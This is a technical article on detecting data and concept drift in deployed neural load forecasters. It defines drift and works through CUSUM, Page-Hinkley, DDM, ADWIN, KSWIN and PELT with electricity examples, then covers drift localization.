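# Detecting data drift and adapting deployed neural forecasters

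## Forecasting models on live data and what counts as drift

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts the next values of one or more time series from their recent values. Power companies, traffic authorities, banks and factories run such models on live data. Engineers train the network on historical records, but the process that generates the data may change after deployment, for example when customers change their habits, someone replaces a sensor or a pandemic empties offices. Researchers use the term "drift" for a change in the distribution that generates the data. The forecaster keeps making predictions whether or not drift has occurred, so its operators need a way to detect drift and a policy for responding to it. A common tool is the drift detector, a procedure that monitors incoming data and raises an alarm when the data suggest that the distribution has changed.

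### A load forecaster in service

Electricity demand, which grid operators call load, is a good running example because the causes of its changes are easy to name and operators use neural networks to predict it. NYISO, which runs New York State's grid, combines a neural network with regression models to forecast hourly load for the current day and the next six, and re-estimates its day-ahead models before June each year. ISO New England pairs a neural network with a similar-day method, which looks for past days that resemble the day being forecast.

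*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) describes a system that Triebe, Passow and colleagues designed with MISO, the grid operator for about 42 million people in 15 US states. At 2 pm, the model uses the last 15 days of hourly load, a temperature forecast and the calendar to predict load for the next 33 hours: the last nine of the current day and all 24 of the next day, for which the operator must schedule generators. One neural network processes the past load and another the temperatures. Simpler terms capture the trend, the daily, weekly and yearly cycles, and the holidays.

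A simplified version predicts only the next 24 hours. Let $v_t$ be the load in hour $t$. The forecaster's input $X_t$ includes a look-back window $[v_{t-L+1}, \dots, v_t]$ of $L = 360$ hours, the temperature forecast and the calendar. Its target is the load over a horizon of $H = 24$ hours, $Y_t = [v_{t+1}, \dots, v_{t+H}]$. To train the model, engineers slide both windows through the historical data one hour at a time, which yields about 26,000 examples from three years of data, and adjust the network's parameters until its errors on these examples are small. Triebe and colleagues trained on 2018 through 2020 and tested on the first nine months of 2021. The usual scores are the mean squared error (MSE), the mean absolute error (MAE), and the MASE, which divides the MAE by that of a naive forecast; lower is better. Their naive forecast repeats the load from 48 hours earlier, because a forecast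 made at 2 pm for tomorrow evening can't use this evening's load, which hasn't been measured yet.

The true values for a forecast arrive late and are called delayed labels. The operator can fully check a forecast made at 2 pm on Tuesday only at 2 pm on Wednesday, and in general $Y_t$ is complete only at time $t + H$. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmix Drift* that for a model that learns in service, the newest complete training pair at time $t$ is therefore $(X_{t-H}, Y_{t-H})$, which in the load example is a day old. The operator can check the first hour of the forecast sooner, by 3 pm on Tuesday, but that hour is usually the easiest to predict. After a real change, the first pair whose look-back window and horizon both lie after the change is complete only $L + H = 384$ hours later, or 16 days.

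### Data drift and concept drift

The joint distribution of inputs and targets has two factors, $P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$, and either can change. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P_t(X) \neq P_{t'}(X)$ for two times $t$ and $t'$. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and targets, $P_t(Y \mid X) \neq P_{t'}(Y \mid X)$. An unusually hot July causes data drift for the load forecaster, because its inputs contain more high temperatures and high loads, but demand on a 35-degree day is the same as before. Rooftop solar causes concept drift, because a district that has added thousands of panels draws less from the grid at noon, given the same recent load, weather forecast and date.

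Terms for drift vary across the literature. Many authors use "concept drift" for any change of distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer's survey *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024) calls a change in $P(X)$ "virtual drift" or "data drift" and a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ "real drift". *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) uses "data drift" as a general term for both.

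The two kinds of drift are also hard to separate in forecasting. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes temporal shift, a change in the mean, variance or autocorrelation of a single series, from concept drift, a change in how outside inputs correlate with the target, and treats concept drift as not inherently a problem for a single series. In the notation above, however, a single series can have concept drift too. A model that predicts load from past load alone depends on the autocorrelation, and when the autocorrelation changes, so does $P(Y \mid X)$. Concept drift can also lead to data drift because the targets later become inputs. If midday load starts to fall short of what the look-back window implies, the low values enter the next look-back window within hours, and the concept drift begins to show up as data drift.

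### The pace of change

In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment, called the change point. The 2020 lockdowns are the standard example. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, report that models built on calendar and weather inputs missed the break and had performed poorly since the pandemic began. Those inputs did not reflect office closures. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a city-scale utility can achieve a day-ahead error below 2% with the usual inputs, but operators' errors grew much larger from March 2020.

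Slower changes come in two forms, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes are often confused. In gradual drift, each observation comes from either the old or the new distribution, and the new one becomes more common over time. For example, when customers at a charging station are moving from evening to overnight charging, the load on its feeder line has the old evening peak on some days and the new overnight peak on others, with the overnight peak becoming steadily more common. The first few days of the new pattern are easy to mistake for noise. *A Behavior-Guided Online Probabilistic Forecasting Method for Electric vehicle Charging Loads* (2026), which covers ten real stations, describes recent changes in behavior as continuously altering the load distribution.

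In incremental drift, by contrast, there is only one distribution at any time, and it moves in small steps. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) puts this as a slight modification, at each time step, of the equations that generate the data. The growth of solar power is the obvious case. California's grid operator has watched its midday net load, meaning demand minus wind and solar output, sink as capacity grew, as described in EIA's *As solar capacity grows, duck curves are getting deeper in California* (2023). No single day marks the change. (The journal version of the survey by Hinder and colleagues words gradual and incremental drift the other way round, so a reader should check which convention a paper follows.)

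In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. In the load example, heating demand vanishes in spring and comes back in autumn. One series can show several of these patterns in a row. *Bridging AI and Energy Forecasting* (2023) includes a load record from January 2018 to November 2020 in which demand drops rapidly when the pandemic arrives, then recovers smoothly, but still ends below its level in the same season before the pandemic.

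### Drift as dependence on time

The usual definition, that two data points in a sample come from different distributions, has a flaw that Hinder and colleagues set out to repair. It makes drift a property of the sample. Someone who records the same source over the same months at two different rates may find drift in one record and none in the other. They therefore treat the time of observation as random too. A distribution $P_T$ gives the chance that an observation falls at time $t$, and for each $t$ a distribution $\mathcal{D}_t$ governs the data at that moment. The stream has drift if two times $T$ and $S$, drawn at random from $P_T$, have a positive probability of carrying different distributions:

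$$\mathbb{P}[\mathcal{D}_T \neq \mathcal{D}_S] > 0.$$

An equivalent statement has turned out to be more useful. Stamp every data point $X$ with its time of arrival $T$. The stream has no drift exactly when $X$ and $T$ are statistically independent, that is, when for every time window $W$ and every set of values $A$

$$\mathbb{P}[T \in W, X \in A] = \mathbb{P}[T \in W]\,\mathbb{P}[X \in A].$$

If $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the same at all times, a point's value is independent of its arrival time $T$. Conversely, if the two are independent, $\mathcal{D}_t$ must give each set of values $A$ its overall probability, except perhaps at a set of times that has no chance of being sampled. Suppose a record of noon loads covers two years, and 10% of all readings lie below some low level. Without drift, about 5% of all readings should be both low and from the second year. If the figure is 9%, the low readings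 are concentrated in the second year and the stream has drifted. Similarly, concept drift means that the target $Y$ still depends on $T$ after conditioning on $X$.

When applied to every hour of the load series, however, the test always finds drift, because load depends on time. For example, load is lower at 4 am than at 6 pm. *Beyond Weather Correlation* (2026), a study of household consumption in Melbourne, describes three cycles: a daily one that follows when people are at home, a weekly one of working days and weekends, and a seasonal one of heating and cooling. Any six hours therefore differ from the six before, and a week in January differs from a week in July. Only windows that cover whole years would look alike, and a year is too long for an operator to wait for an alarm.

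The independence result also assumes that observations do not depend on one another, but hourly loads clearly do. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) notes that temporal dependence can exist while the concept stays fixed, and illustrates temporal dependence with an electricity benchmark. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) shows that a stream with concept drift always has temporal dependence. Finding that neighboring readings depend on each other therefore does not show whether the concept has drifted.

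In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue that drift is hard to identify in a time series because there is only one history to observe. With independent data, an analyst can estimate the distribution at a given moment by collecting more points and narrowing the window around it. In a time series, a particular evening, such as that of 1 March 2026, happens only once. Extra readings from that evening mostly repeat each other, and a longer window includes any changes that happened in the meantime.

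The statistical notion of stationarity doesn't help either. It requires the distribution across all possible histories to be the same at every time. Consider a process that starts at $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds and flips sign once, at a random moment. The odds are even at any given time, so the process is stationary under this definition, yet every history contains a jump. Conversely, a sine wave with a random starting phase is non-stationary unless the phase is uniform over the full cycle, yet two readings are enough to determine the phase and predict everything that follows.

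Where analysts expect a seasonal pattern, the paper proposes counting data as drifted only if it changes "in a way our model cannot cope with without retraining". The formal version is called consistency. A record is consistent relative to a class of models if cutting it into windows, and fitting the best model in the class to each window, never gives a lower total loss than the single best model for the whole record. In that case, nothing has drifted relative to that class. An ordinary year of load is roughly consistent for models with daily, weekly and yearly terms, but for models that predict a constant it stops being consistent within hours. On noisy data, separate models nearly always fit a little better, so a practical test has to allow for noise.

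### Variation that the inputs explain

Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026) similarly define drift by conditioning on the inputs in *Black-Mamba*, a forecasting architecture that updates a memory while in service. Let $\mathcal{I}(t)$ be the information available to the forecaster at time $t$: past load, weather forecast, hour, weekday and season. The quantity to monitor is $P_t = P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{I}(t))$, the distribution of the next value given this information. Variation explained by the inputs should not trigger a response. Soriano and colleagues reserve "distribution drift" for the change over time that remains after conditioning. Daily and weekly cycles disappear from this remainder once the right inputs are present, and forecasters can learn them. *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks* (2025) credits periodic calendar encodings with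 letting a recurrent network represent the hourly, weekly and seasonal demand cycles of Córdoba province. When Soriano and colleagues ran drift diagnostics on common forecasting benchmarks, they found material concept drift only in the exchange-rate and traffic series, not in the electricity series.

On this account, the same event can be drift for one forecaster and explained variation for another. The California Energy Commission (2021) noted that the state's grid operator did not measure the output of solar panels behind customers' meters. For a load forecaster without that information, the fall in midday demand caused by those panels is drift, because its inputs don't explain it. If the inputs include an estimate of rooftop output, they explain much of the fall.

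The 2023 and 2026 proposals disagree about whether a record heat wave counts as drift. If demand on a 42-degree day follows the same law as before, the conditional distribution is unchanged and Soriano and colleagues would see no drift. But a network trained only on cooler days has approximated that law only for those days, and may predict badly on a hotter one. That would count as drift under the other proposal, which tests whether the model performs adequately without retraining. This second definition matters more to an operator, since the forecasts go wrong whichever definition is used. It is also harder to apply, because it depends on the particular model and on true values that arrive a day late.

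### What it means to call a segment drifting

A detector labels a segment of a stream as drifting if the segment appears to follow a changed distribution, and as non-drifting if it appears to follow the reference distribution. The label therefore depends on both the reference window, which is older data the operator treats as normal, and the current window of recent data that the detector compares with it. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes reference windows that stay fixed, grow, or slide along with the stream. If the reference is fixed at last January, all of July counts as drifting. If it slides to cover the four weeks before the current window, July looks much more normal, but so does the slow loss of midday load to solar panels, because the reference moves with it. A reference from the same weeks a year earlier removes the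 seasonal difference and still reveals a year of solar growth. But it also reflects last year's weather, so a cool July in the reference can make an average one look like drift.

The length of the current window matters as much as its position. A six-hour window mostly reflects the time of day, whereas a window whose length is a multiple of 168 hours has the same mix of hours and weekdays as its reference. But longer windows dilute recent changes, because the comparison reflects the average over the window. A change that began yesterday fills only a seventh of a one-week window.

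A segment can also lie in time or in data space. In time, change points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ cut the series into $m + 1$ stretches, each with roughly constant statistics, and the drifting segment might be everything since March. In data space, the segment is the set of observations that changed. Rooftop solar, for example, changes load around noon on clear days, while nights in the same weeks still follow the old pattern. Some series may not have drifted at all. Triebe and colleagues point out that solar power and electrification spread unevenly, so load grows more volatile at some points of the grid and not at others. An engineer may start from the stretch of time when choosing data for retraining, but needs to know which observations changed to find the cause.

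### Three answers to drift

Some operators compare incoming look-back windows with a reference and raise an alarm when the two differ, without waiting for true values. Others monitor forecast errors, which requires waiting for the true values, and raise an alarm when the model gets worse. A third group uses no detector and keeps adjusting the model as data arrive, for instance with a small training step at each new true value, so they need not decide whether a change was real.

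## How a detector cuts a stream into segments

Operators can use largely the same algorithms to monitor inputs and forecast errors. A detector reads a stream of numbers, such as daily loads, temperatures or forecast errors, one at a time and checks whether they still follow the reference distribution. If they don't, it estimates when the change happened and cuts the stream there, starting a new segment.

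### The detection loop

The operator first chooses a reference window and summarizes it, for instance as a mean, a histogram or a stored sample. The detector summarizes the latest data in the same way and computes a statistic that measures the distance between the two summaries. A distance of 0.3 between two histograms is hard to interpret without knowing how large that distance gets by chance, so many detectors convert it into a p-value or compare it with a threshold that depends on the number of samples. Hinder and colleagues list this normalization as a separate step. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic crosses the threshold.

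The reference has to cover the normal range of the data. In *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations*, Sun, Lim and colleagues (2025) used the start of a muscle-signal recording as the reference and measured each later window's distance from it. The distance seldom stayed low, even under normal conditions, so a threshold on it would label most of the recording as drifting. Cycles in hourly load would also count as drift, so an operator should remove them first, for example by monitoring forecast errors or the difference from the same hour a week earlier.

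The alarm comes after the change, so the program still has to work out where to cut the stream. Many programs skip this step and treat the time of the alarm as the time of the change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a general loop in which the program keeps a buffer of the latest samples, retrains on the whole buffer at an alarm and then empties it. If the buffer holds 500 samples and the alarm comes 100 samples after the change, 400 of the samples it retrains on come from the old regime.

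After the cut, the operator labels the older samples as non-drifting and the newer ones as drifting, and resets the detector with a reference from the new segment. Without a reset, the alarm would go off again at every step, because the data still differ from the old reference. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* recommends switching the detector off for a fixed period while the program estimates the new mean. Engineers call this period a cooldown. A cooldown works only if changes are further apart than its length, since a second change during it would become part of the new reference. For a detector that monitors the load forecaster's errors, a natural cooldown is 384 hours, the time it takes to complete the first training pair that lies wholly in the new regime.

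### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up small deviations until together they are too large to be chance. Suppose the values $y_k$ have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their mean moves from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ at an unknown time. Each value contributes a score, the logarithm of its probability density after the change divided by its density before:

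$$s_k = \ln\frac{p_1(y_k)}{p_0(y_k)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(y_k-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right).$$

The score is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it, so its running total first falls and then rises. The test measures how far the total has climbed above its lowest point so far, which takes one line to compute:

$$g_k = \max(0,\; g_{k-1}+s_k).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $g_k$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Most users drop the constant factor in front of the bracket. They subtract the old mean and an allowance $\nu$ from each value, add the result to the sum, and reset the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. The allowance should be half the expected change, according to the formula. *Adaptive Filtering and Change Detection* (Gustafsson and Wahlberg, 2005) gives the same rule of thumb. The user therefore has to guess the size of the change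 in advance, and may choose the smallest change worth catching, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. To catch falls as well as rises, the user runs a second sum on the values with their signs reversed.

### One change, three times

Suppose an operator records each day's average gap between measured and forecast load, in hundreds of megawatts. The gap averages 0 for eight days. On day 9 an aluminum smelter connects to the grid and the average gap becomes 2. For simplicity, the forecaster does not adjust. The operator sets the allowance to 1, half the change, and the threshold to 4.

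| Day | Gap | Gap minus 1 | Sum $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 9 (smelter connects) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The change point is day 9 and the alarm comes on day 12. To estimate when the change happened, the operator finds the last day on which the sum was zero, which is day 9, and starts the new segment on day 10.

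Day 9 is in the wrong segment because its gap of 0.8 looked like that of an ordinary day. Cutting at the alarm instead would leave days 9, 10 and 11 in the non-drifting segment and raise its mean from 0 to about 0.5. The cut can also come too early. If the gap on day 8 had been 1.6, the sum would have been 0.6 after day 8 and 0.4 after day 9. It would not have returned to zero, so the drifting segment would have begun on day 8, a normal day.

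The example also shows why a cooldown helps. At the alarm, the new segment is three days long and has an average gap of 2.5, although the true mean is 2. The estimate is too high because unusually large values pushed the sum over the threshold. An operator who waits a few more days before setting the new reference gets a better estimate.

The allowance affects where the detector cuts the stream as well as when it raises the alarm. Gustafsson and Wahlberg run the test on a series whose mean rises from 0 to 1 after 25 samples, once with a threshold of 10 and no allowance, and once with a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5. Without noise, both versions would raise the alarm on the 11th changed sample. With noise, the version without an allowance has nothing to pull its sum back toward zero before the change, so its last reset, where the detector places the cut, may come well before sample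 25.

### The Page-Hinkley form

In the worked example the operator knew that the old mean was 0. The Page-Hinkley test, as Sun and colleagues describe it, compares each value with the running average instead. With $\bar y_i$ the average of the first $i$ values, it computes

$$m_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(y_i-\bar y_i-\nu\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_k-\min_{j\le k} m_j$ exceeds $h$. Subtracting the lowest point so far has the same effect as resetting the sum to zero, so the two tests differ only in their reference.

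On a short record, that difference can make the Page-Hinkley test miss a change. Suppose the gaps on days 13 to 16 are 2.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 1.3. With the same allowance and threshold as before, the Page-Hinkley sum reaches 3.1 on day 12, peaks at 3.7 on day 15 and falls to 3.0 on day 16, without raising an alarm. By then the running average has risen to 1.0, so further days near 2 no longer add to the sum. A longer history nearly eliminates the problem. If the gap had been exactly 0 for 80 days and exactly 2 afterward, both tests would have raised the alarm on the fifth changed day.

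### DDM and its warning zone

The drift detection method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed, reads a sequence of right and wrong predictions. After $i$ predictions it computes the share of wrong ones, $p_i$, and the standard deviation of that share, $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. There are two thresholds:

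- the warning level, $p_i+s_i \ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$;
- the drift level, $p_i+s_i \ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$.

Starting at the warning, the program stores incoming samples, which form a third zone between the non-drifting and drifting segments. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, the program places the cut at the warning and trains a new model on the stored samples. If the rate falls back instead, the program treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old segment open.

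A load forecast is not simply right or wrong, so an operator who uses DDM must define a miss, such as an error above 5%. Suppose that 100 of the first 1,000 forecasts were misses. Then $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $s_{\min}=0.0095$, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at 0.128. If the miss rate then jumps to 30% and the misses are evenly spaced, the warning comes at the 49th forecast after the jump and the alarm at the 104th. The new model trains on the 56 samples from the warning to the alarm, while the 48 samples between the jump and the warning stay in the old segment.

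The delay grows with the length of the quiet period, because $p_i$ averages over everything since the last reset. After a quiet period of 10,000 forecasts instead of 1,000, the same jump would take about 150 forecasts to reach the warning level and about 300 to reach the drift level. Khan and Sadaoui describe a later variant, RDDM, which discards outdated samples and reacts earlier.

Gama and colleagues checked the position of DDM's cut on data from the Australian electricity market, where a decision tree predicted whether the price would rise or fall. To find the best starting date, they retrained the tree repeatedly, dropping the oldest week of data each time. On the final week (336 half-hour periods), the tree's error rate was 19.0% when trained from the best date, 19.9% from DDM's cut, 23.5% on the full record and 24.7% on the last year. On the final day, DDM's cut matched the best date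 at 10.4%, but this is weaker evidence that the cut was in a useful place, because a day has only 48 periods and the tree trained on the last year made just one more error, six instead of five.

### ADWIN and its growing window

In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed ADWIN so that users don't have to guess how fast the data change. It keeps a window of recent values that grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they don't. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes the procedure. ADWIN adds each new value to the window, then goes through the ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two parts differ enough at any split, it reports drift, removes the oldest value and checks again, until the parts don't differ enough at any split. To save memory,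 it groups old values into buckets of exponentially growing size and stores only the sum and variance of each.

For values between 0 and 1, the basic rule fires when the means of the two parts differ by more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the lengths of the two parts, $n$ is their total and $\delta$ is the risk of a false alarm that the user accepts. The $n$ inside the logarithm allows for the many splits that the algorithm tries. With 150 errors on each side and $\delta=0.05$, $m$ is 75 and the logarithm of 24,000 is 10.09, so

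$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{10.09/150}\approx 0.26.$$

If an operator scales the errors so that 1 stands for 1,000 megawatts, the average error has to rise by about 260 megawatts before ADWIN fires. To detect a rise of 100 megawatts, it would need about 1,220 errors on each side. The quantity $m$ is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths, although Khan and Sadaoui call it the harmonic mean. Using the full harmonic mean gives a threshold of 0.18 instead of 0.26. Software often uses a tighter bound that takes the variance into account, so it fires on smaller differences when the errors vary little.

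Just after an alarm, ADWIN's window does not match the new segment well. Suppose the scaled error is 0.2 for 150 samples and 0.5 from then on, without noise. ADWIN raises an alarm at the 87th new error, then removes old values only until the difference is within the bound, which takes four removals. The window still holds 146 old errors and 87 new ones, so an operator who trained on it at that point would be using mostly outdated samples. Even after 150 new errors, 86 old ones remain. The split that triggered the alarm, between samples 150 and 151, is a much better place for the cut.

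### KSWIN and changes of shape

The tests above all track an average, so a change that leaves the average alone can escape them. KSWIN, which Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020), in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, introduced, compares whole distributions. It keeps a sliding window of the last $n$ values. The newest $r$ values form the set $R$, and the algorithm draws another $r$ at random from the older part of the window to form the set $W$. For every level $x$ it computes the share of values at or below $x$ in each set, $F_R(x)$ and $F_W(x)$, and takes the largest difference between the two. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The alarm condition is

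$$\sup_x |F_W(x)-F_R(x)| > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\alpha}{r}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level.

With $r=30$, the value Raab and colleagues chose, and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 0.32. The usual two-sided test has $\alpha/2$ in the logarithm, which would give 0.35. Because the detector repeats the test at every step, they also divide $\alpha$ by 60. The paper prints the result as 0.0001, which would give a threshold of 0.55, but 0.05/60 is about 0.0008, which gives 0.49.

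Suppose the daily gap between measured and forecast load alternates between −1 and +1, and later between −3 and +3. The average stays at 0, and the CUSUM from the smelter example never gets past 2. KSWIN detects the change because half of the recent values lie below −2 and none of the older ones do, a distance of 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.49. More realistic changes are harder to catch. When the spread of a normal distribution doubles, the two distribution functions differ by at most 0.16, and with 30 samples the test would usually miss it. A larger $r$ lowers the threshold, but Raab and colleagues warn that large windows make the test too sensitive and produce many false positives.

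Another weakness of KSWIN is that it tests one variable at a time, so a forecaster with many inputs needs many tests at every step. It also samples the older values at random, so two runs on the same data can disagree. Raab and colleagues note that when a stream keeps switching between the same few regimes, the random sample may contain the same mixture of regimes as the newest values and hide the switching. KSWIN also places the cut imprecisely, because after an alarm it takes the newest $r$ values as the new regime, whether the change happened 15 samples ago or 100.

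### PELT and stored series

CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, DDM, ADWIN and KSWIN process values as they arrive. PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", looks back over a stored series and places all the cuts together. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, define the best segmentation as the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\mathcal{C}\left(y_{(\tau_{i-1}+1):\tau_i}\right)+\beta m .$$

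Here $m$ is the number of cuts, the $\tau_i$ are their positions, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the cost of a segment, which measures how badly a single distribution fits it. For changes in the mean, the cost can be the sum of squared distances from the segment's average. Every extra cut improves the fit a little, even in pure noise, so a penalty $\beta$ is added for each one.

The algorithm builds the solution from left to right. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest total for the first $s$ values, with $F(0)=-\beta$. If the last cut comes after value $t$, the total is the best result up to $t$ plus the cost of one more segment, so

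$$F(s)=\min_{t<s}\left[F(t)+\mathcal{C}\left(y_{(t+1):s}\right)+\beta\right].$$

Trying every $t$ for every $s$ takes about 38 million segment costs for a year of hourly data. PELT saves work by discarding candidates. If

$$F(t)+\mathcal{C}\left(y_{(t+1):s}\right)+K\ge F(s),$$

then $t$ can never again be the best position for the last cut. $K$ is a constant that depends on the cost function, and for squared distances it is 0. As *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) points out, a candidate that meets the condition once is out for good.

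In the 16-day smelter example with $\beta=4$, the squared distances add up to 24.0 with no cut. A cut after day 8, the true position, reduces them to 8.0, or 12.0 with the penalty. A cut after day 9 reduces them to 7.0, or 11.0 with the penalty, so PELT begins the new segment on day 10, as the CUSUM estimate did. Even with the whole record available, PELT puts day 9 in the wrong segment because that day's gap of 0.8 is closer to 0 than to 2. PELT also prunes during the search. On day 12, it drops the possibility of a single segment from day 1 because the left side of the condition is 15.0, which exceeds the 9.5 for $F(12)$.

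The penalty determines how many cuts the detector makes. Nothing happened on day 13, but an additional cut after it would reduce the squared distances by 1.0. The detector would reject this cut with a penalty of 4 but make it with a penalty of 0.5. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls the penalty, $\beta$, a smoothing parameter. Killick and colleagues mention two standard choices for likelihood-based costs, $2p$ and $p\ln n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters that each cut adds. For a year of hourly data and $p=2$, these are 4 and about 18.

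PELT's running time is proportional to the length of the series if the number of changes grows with it. On a long record without changes, PELT discards few candidates and the time grows with the square of the length. An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single cut and then repeats the search on each side of it. It is faster than PELT but can miss the best segmentation, and it was substantially less accurate in the simulations by Killick and colleagues. On live data, an operator has to rerun PELT as the record grows, and the latest cuts may move. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* applies PELT to the inputs of an electricity forecaster and retrains the forecaster on the data after the last cut.

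### What a cut leaves open

A cut on the inputs does not show whether the forecaster has become less accurate. Raab and colleagues assume that whenever the relation between inputs and targets changes, the inputs change too. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) says KSWIN relies on the reverse assumption, that any change in the inputs also changes the relation. Neither assumption holds in general. An unusually hot July can change the inputs while the relation stays the same. New rooftop solar panels change the relation, but a detector that watches only temperature and calendar inputs would miss them. A cut on the forecast errors does show that accuracy has dropped, but not that retraining would restore it, because a stormy month may be harder to predict. Hinder and colleagues describe the connection between a model's loss and real drift as vague and heavily dependent on the type of model.

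The cut also doesn't explain the change. The gaps in the smelter example could also have come from a faulty meter or from a program that began to count one substation twice. The operator should retrain the model if the smelter caused the gaps, replace the meter if it is faulty, or correct the program if it is double counting, but the series and its cut would look the same in each case. Sometimes only the correlation between several variables shifts, so the change doesn't show up in any single one. Finding out which samples and features changed is a separate task.

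The cut also doesn't show how long the new regime will last. The latest segment has no end yet, and a holiday week looks the same as a permanent change for its first few days. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes Bayesian detectors that assume a change occurs at each step with a fixed probability $\rho$, so the average wait until the next change is $1/\rho$ steps. But the operator has to choose $\rho$, and someone who has seen three real changes in three years has little to base it on.

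## Finding which samples, features and series have drifted

A cut divides a stream by date, but the data before and after it rarely differ in every respect. In the rooftop solar example, they differ only on clear middays. Hinder and colleagues call the search for the affected data "drift localization".

### The drift locus

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, define the affected part precisely. Let $\mathcal{D}_0$ and $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the distributions before and after the change point. A drift locus is a set $L$ of possible data values outside which the two distributions agree:

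$$\mathcal{D}_0(A \setminus L) = \mathcal{D}_1(A \setminus L) \quad \text{for every set of values } A.$$

The whole data space always meets this condition, so the goal is to find the smallest set that does. This set is unique, ignoring values that have zero probability, and it is empty exactly when there is no drift.

Suppose an engineer has 100 load readings from before the panels and 100 from after:

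| Kind of reading | Before | After | Share from after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night or cloudy | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Clear noon, high load | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Clear noon, low load | 10 | 30 | 75% |

The drift locus consists of the two noon rows. It contains 40 readings from before the cut and 40 from after it, because it includes kinds of readings that have become rare as well as kinds that have become common. The other 60 readings on each side are outside the locus, so an operator who discards everything before the cut loses 60 readings that still describe the district correctly.

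The last column suggests how to find the locus, because outside the locus a reading's value gives no information about whether it came before or after the cut. Hinder and colleagues use a drift detector to label every sample "before" or "after". They set one sample aside, train a classifier on the others to predict the label, and compare the predicted probabilities for the held-out sample with the overall shares of the two labels. The sample belongs to the locus if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeds a threshold. In the table this divergence is 0.13 for the noon readings and 0 for the rest.

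With a load series, the engineer has to leave the date out of the samples, since a classifier that can use it separates the two periods perfectly and puts every sample in the locus. The windows should also cover the same hours and season, or the locus will mostly reflect differences in weather. If the samples contain only the forecaster's inputs, the method can find only data drift. Adding the measured load lets it find concept drift too, but the locus then mixes the two kinds.

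Solar capacity grows over years, so there may be no single date that splits the data into before and after. For such cases Hinder and colleagues describe drift segmentation, which divides the data space into regions whose samples share the same pattern over time. A model such as a decision tree learns to predict each sample's arrival time $t$ and its powers $t^2, \dots, t^d$ from the sample, and each leaf of the tree becomes a segment. One leaf might hold high loads at noon on clear days, which become steadily rarer over two years, and another might hold winter evenings, which return every December.

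### Testing one neighborhood at a time

Real data are not already grouped, so most localization methods form groups of samples and test each one by comparing its share of later samples with the share in the whole data set. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of forming the groups. Some methods repeatedly split the data space along its coordinate axes, some use clustering, and one takes each sample's nearest neighbors.

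These tests have little power because each uses only the samples in its own group. Suppose there are 500 samples, half of them from after the cut, in 20 groups of 25. By chance, the share of later samples in a group varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the engineer wants at most a 5% risk of any false flag across the 20 groups, that share has to reach about 80% before a group counts as drifting. In a single group of 500, 57% would be enough.

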